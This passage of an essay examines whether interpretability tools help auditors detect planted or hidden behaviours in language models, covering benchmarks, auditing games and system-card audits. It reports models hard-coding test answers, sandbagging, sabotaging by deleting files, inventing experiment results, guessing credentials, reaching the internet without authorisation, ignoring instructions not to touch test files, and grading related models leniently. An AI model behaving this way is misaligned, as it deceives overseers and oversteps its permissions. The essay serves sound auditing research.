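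Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those that read them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

The agent also failed to work out what the evidence meant. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about coding. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

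People had similar trouble with SHAP's scores in the census experiment by Chen and colleagues, though perhaps for different reasons. A more capable agent might use the tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow.

The three best tools all had a helper that generated varied prompts, so the helper may explain their lead over the interpretability tools as much as the kind of access does. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier. Because every model had a planted behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

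### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviours that arose naturally. In one example, the model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. The misleading names "max" and "min" may have caused this error. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers, down from 26 of 30.

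They automated this kind of investigation in a system called CHIVE:

1. Collect 30 answers from a model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have an AI investigator pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in various ways, collect new answers each time, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Turn the results into claims that a certain edit would change the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed its frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15.

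A second agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated how likely each claim was to be true. It always had access to the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Half the claims were false, and the false ones were plausible because the investigator had thought them worth testing. Unlike AuditBench, the test therefore penalised false alarms.

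None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, each tool changed the agent's AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, however many consultations the researchers allowed, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same for a second target model and for agents based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

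The tools' outputs did change the agent's answers, helping in some cases and misleading it in others, so this result can't be explained by the agent ignoring the tools. For short conversations, the researchers also gave the agent every description from the natural-language autoencoder at once, so that it couldn't overlook any, but this didn't help either.

The natural-language autoencoder's outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For claims where the edit did change the behaviour, an AI judge found an explicit causal statement in the output only 0.6% of the time. The agent had to infer the cause from hints, many of which were already in the conversation.

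Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games. Planting a behaviour through narrow training often leaves traces unrelated to the conversation. If a model has learned to guard a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, and it may be the secret. In the Gemma example, "max" and "min" do appear in the prompt, and it is hard to know whether they caused the error.

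The agent could only read the network's activity. It couldn't edit the prompt or use steering, because editing would amount to running the experiment it was supposed to predict, and steering would come close. The study therefore provides no evidence about tools that work by intervening. It also tests whether the agent can confirm a named cause, which anyone who can edit the input can check without a tool, as with the hospital tag. The researchers accept this and present the test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can answer, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested.

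Interpretability tools may be better for suggesting causes than for checking them, but one experiment suggests that a capable language model may be able to propose the same causes without looking inside the network. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, both models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The experiment covered only four cases, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions.

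### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

If planted behaviours leave unnatural traces, a tool's success may depend on how researchers planted them. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 small models and three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might seem better on some models just because their behaviour was stronger. AuditBench did not match its models like this, so part of the difference between its training methods may reflect the strength of the behaviours.

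Even after this adjustment, the tools' success varied widely between training methods, and a method that made one behaviour easy to find could make another hard. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the results. Mixing in unrelated data, which should make a planted behaviour more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, the behaviour was harder to find in two, easier in two, and about equally hard in four.

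Behaviours built into a model's original training were usually among the hardest to find, compared with those added afterwards. Behaviours were also hard to find in "student" models trained on the answers of a model that had the behaviour. Agents using activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% in students. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the material researchers write to plant a behaviour has an unnatural style, which a student doesn't pick up because it sees only its teacher's ordinary answers.

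The models had only about a billion parameters each, and the behaviours were simple, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. But a tool's score on one set of planted behaviours is clearly not its general success rate. The best results generally required comparing the altered model with a reference model that lacked the behaviour. The winners of the image-classifier competition also had such a model to compare against.

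### Games with people since 2025

A few later studies have involved people, but they don't show whether interpretability tools help people. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave one experienced auditor five versions of Claude. Two were harmless. The other three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting files, but not to hide it from auditors. The auditor had two hours to judge the models, after a program had produced about 2,100 test conversations.

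The auditor classified all five models correctly, which guessing would achieve about once in 32 tries. The program's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had detected incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual conversations, but this got lost in the overall summary. The auditor found this behaviour by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. So a person added a great deal in this game by reading what the models wrote, without any interpretability tool.

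In a harder auditing game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a human team could not reliably tell harmless models from models trained to hide their abilities.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent* comes closer to testing the tools with people. It applied sparse autoencoders to records of language models learning to play the strategy game Diplomacy, and included two user studies to validate the features the autoencoders found. However, it studied behaviour that emerged in training rather than a planted fault with a known answer. No experiment yet seems to have randomly assigned people to audit a language model with or without interpretability tools and counted how many found a planted behaviour.

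## Whether the human limits carry over to audits of frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable current language models, now cite interpretability evidence when they judge how safe a model is. No experiment has measured whether such evidence helps human auditors find a planted behaviour, so the only way to judge whether the limits found in the user studies apply to these audits is to compare the audits with the studies.

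### How two published audits used interpretability

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes this procedure:

1. Behavioural monitoring flagged transcripts as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of the model.
2. An AI investigator based on Claude read the transcripts with a natural-language autoencoder. It looked for places where the descriptions of the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote, or went beyond it.
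3. Claude grouped the findings into patterns of behaviour, and people reviewed the groups.

The patterns included leaving out an important caveat and knowingly making something up. Anthropic concluded that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. It reports no comparison in which the investigator read the same transcripts without the tool.

In one chat, the model had no means of running code, but it wrote two computer opponents for a browser game and claimed that one "wins decisively" in its runs. The tool described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". A careful reader could tell from the transcript alone that the runs never happened. The tool added a sign that the model internally represented them as invented, which matters for deciding whether the claim was a lie or a mistake.

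In April 2026, Anthropic reported a more targeted search on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers chose concepts in advance, such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and found sparse-autoencoder features for them. During training, software flagged transcripts in which a feature was more active than in about 99% of a reference set. Claude grouped the transcripts and removed uninteresting groups, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

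In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files that showed how its work would be graded. A program that read only the text might also have flagged those searches, but Anthropic reports no comparison with such a program. Audits of this kind have continued. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on model internals in the system card for Anthropic's November model.

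### The argument for expecting the same limits

The argument that these limits carry over to audits of frontier models assumes that auditors, like participants in the user studies, face defects that nobody has named, see the model's outputs beside the explanations, and are inclined to accept a plausible account of the model. If those assumptions hold, interpretability evidence may reassure auditors more than it helps them detect defects.

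How reassuring a clean audit should be depends on how often auditors catch real defects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a serious hidden defect, and auditors wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones. If they catch 40% of the defective models, 870 models pass, of which 60 are defective, so a model that passes still has about a 7% chance of being defective, down from 10% before the audit. If they catch 90%, that chance falls to about 1%. A detailed account of the model's inner workings could make people as confident in the weaker audit as they should be in the stronger one.

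The argument applies mainly to results that show no problem. Interpretability evidence can also raise doubts about a model. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic cited such evidence as indicating that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive.

### Do auditors face unknown defects?

The human limits carry over, at least in part. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and one of its four supporting claims rests on the alignment assessment, so the audit has to provide evidence about faults nobody has named. But the April search started mostly from a list of concepts, and the September investigator read transcripts that already looked suspicious. Both were closer to the position of participants who had received a warning. Both would probably have missed a defect that was not on the list and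 did not trigger the monitoring.

The limits found in the user studies may not carry over to auditors, who are specialists with days or weeks to work, whereas most study participants had minutes. Anthropic says its September assessment drew on "many person-days of expert time", including expert review of hundreds of transcripts. Expert reading found a fault that nobody had planted. Some training exercises showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. The researchers built a separate test, in which every Claude model they tried guessed at credentials in every run. They then audited all the computer-use exercises and found that about half rewarded hacks or left room for them.

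This is good evidence that expertise and time help, but the first discovery came from reading what the model did, not from examining its internal activity. The medical audits of COVID-19 and skin-cancer classifiers are better evidence that experts with time can use explanations to find faults, although neither had a comparison group. Specialists can also miss things. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents. Nobody seems to have tested whether specialists gain more from interpretability tools than from spending the same time on transcripts.

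AI agents can also read far more than people can. The automated behavioural audit in September ran about 4,100 investigations per model, which gives it a better chance of finding rare behaviours. But in a separate review, Anthropic used an agentic search to find evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts led to three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Staff noticed that set only while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. The agents missed this case even though they were looking for a known problem, so the volume they can read doesn't guarantee that they will find unknown problems.

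### What the explanations add to the outputs

In both audits, the auditors saw the model's words and actions as well as the tool's output. People in the image studies relied on wrong labels when they could see them, and auditors may rely on a model's visible behavior in the same way. This is often sensible, because a transcript of a model deleting someone's files is direct evidence of a problem. It is a weakness when the model behaves well for the wrong reason, like the knee model that gives correct grades because of a hospital tag.

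The September card describes a possible case in which a user became heavily dependent on the model over many simulated months. The model declined to make major decisions for the user and recommended a therapist. Nobody mentioned grading, but the natural-language autoencoder described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example". The transcript gave little sign of this until much later, when the model briefly considered whether the scenario was a roleplay or a test. If the autoencoder's description is right, the model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real user.

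Descriptions like this one support another objection, that modern tools can identify what a model has represented because they produce text or named features instead of heat maps. But a readable description can still be wrong, as the natural-language autoencoder's false claims about texts have shown. In April, Anthropic used a similar tool to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. The tool's descriptions agreed only weakly with a probe, a simpler measure computed directly from the network's activity, so at least one of the two must often have been wrong.

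The objection also depends on auditors judging better when the evidence is easier to read, but people in the census survey did not voice more suspicions when shown the more readable plots.

### Can a plausible account mislead an auditor?

Two cases in the April assessment show how much room for interpretation auditors have. In one, the model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and used it without saying so. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the search was an accident. In the other, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. Descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it was considering how a grader would react, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for this. The researchers trusted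 the descriptions and suspected that it had failed to learn the feature.

Auditors can reasonably treat a missing feature as evidence that the problem is absent or as a limitation of the tool. If they can choose between these readings case by case, they can fit the results to almost any account. A missing feature is reassuring only if auditors know how often it is active when the problem is present.

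Auditors can intervene on the model, which is the best answer to this worry. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that point, and had the model continue many times while steering its internal activity. Destructive actions became more common when it was steered towards "peaceful" or "relaxed", and less common when it was steered towards frustration or paranoia. In a session where the model was searching for credentials, strengthening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching, often because the model refused to continue. Someone who had read only the labels might well have predicted the opposite. People looking at a fixed heat map had no comparable way to test their interpretation.

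*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* also points out three limits of steering: changing one feature can affect several behaviours, the same change may work on some inputs and fail on others, and several features may appear to drive one behaviour with no clear way to identify the real cause. A control helps with the first problem. When Anthropic suppressed a model's representations of being tested, it also tried random changes of a similar kind, and these had smaller effects on the model's cooperation with misuse.

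The objection also applies only if auditors carry out the intervention. In the case of the deleted test file, Anthropic says it did not test whether the model's apparent thoughts about a grader affected its behavior.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

If agents do most of the reading, people may approve conclusions they have not checked. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, using a system that divides an audit into three kinds of task. An agent does automated tasks alone, a person decides on an agent's proposals in augmented tasks, and people do reserved tasks without help.

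In their experiment, 71 students looked for failures in a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with help from three AI agents and 12 minutes without it. One agent suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures in the replies, and the third drafted the report. The average share of messages that produced a failure rose from 4.0% without the agents to 14.2% with them. Students also tried a wider range of strategies with the agents, although some said the suggestions had narrowed their own ideas.

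People did much less of the judging. The students formally had the final say, but they mostly accepted what the agents gave them. The second agent reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those. Yet only 51 of the 310 exchanges counted as successful attacks. The gap may reflect different definitions of failure, but some students also complained that the agent flagged harmless replies. Students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged.

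The students had 12 minutes and used no interpretability tools, so their behavior is weak evidence of how specialists behave. But the September audit also asked people to review findings that Claude had selected and grouped, and Anthropic does not report how often the reviewers disagreed. Auditors could measure this by adding findings they know to be false and counting how many the reviewers reject.

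Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems. The practitioners wanted to know what an audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix. They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents themselves, which matters when an agent judges a related model. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour slightly more leniently, by 0.1 points out of 10, when told that Claude was responsible.

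### What auditors should report

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that interpretability can itself evaluate a model, rather than only supplement behavioural tests, if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The paper's reason is that two models with identical outputs may work in very different ways.

The paper gives the example of a neuron that is active whenever a translation model makes "the doctor" masculine in Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to the profession, which would suggest bias, or to a male person. Only sentences that break this pattern can distinguish the two explanations. According to the paper, none of four common families of methods yet meets all three standards. It rates sparse autoencoders as not reproducible, citing a refusal feature that researchers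 found in chat data but that did not carry over to web text.

Outside reviewers already assess the transparency and verifiability of system cards, as in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. For interpretability evidence to count, auditors should report four things:

1. *The baseline.* Auditors should say what the same investigators, with the same time and number of attempts, found without the tool. Simple methods can be hard to beat. Anthropic struggled to trace changes in Mythos Preview's behaviour to particular internal features, but in some cases found a likely source by searching the training data for key phrases.
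2. *The false-alarm rate on sound models.* Nobody can guarantee that a frontier model is sound, so auditors may have to use smaller models with and without a planted defect, or ordinary transcripts. In April, Anthropic found signs that the model suspected a test in 7.6% of its turns in the behavioural audit, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions. This is a useful control, though the researchers note that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes conversations. Even a low rate can swamp reviewers. If 100 transcripts in a million contain a real problem, a tool that flags 80 of them and 1% of the rest produces about 125 false alarms for every correct one.
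3. *Whether the auditors were blind to the defect.* This includes who chose the concepts, the layer of the network and the transcripts, and what they already knew. Finding a fault in a transcript that monitoring has flagged is easier than finding it in a random sample.
4. *The confirming intervention.* Auditors should state what they changed, what they predicted beforehand, what happened, and what a random change of the same size did. If they made no such test, they should present their account of the model's motives as a hypothesis.
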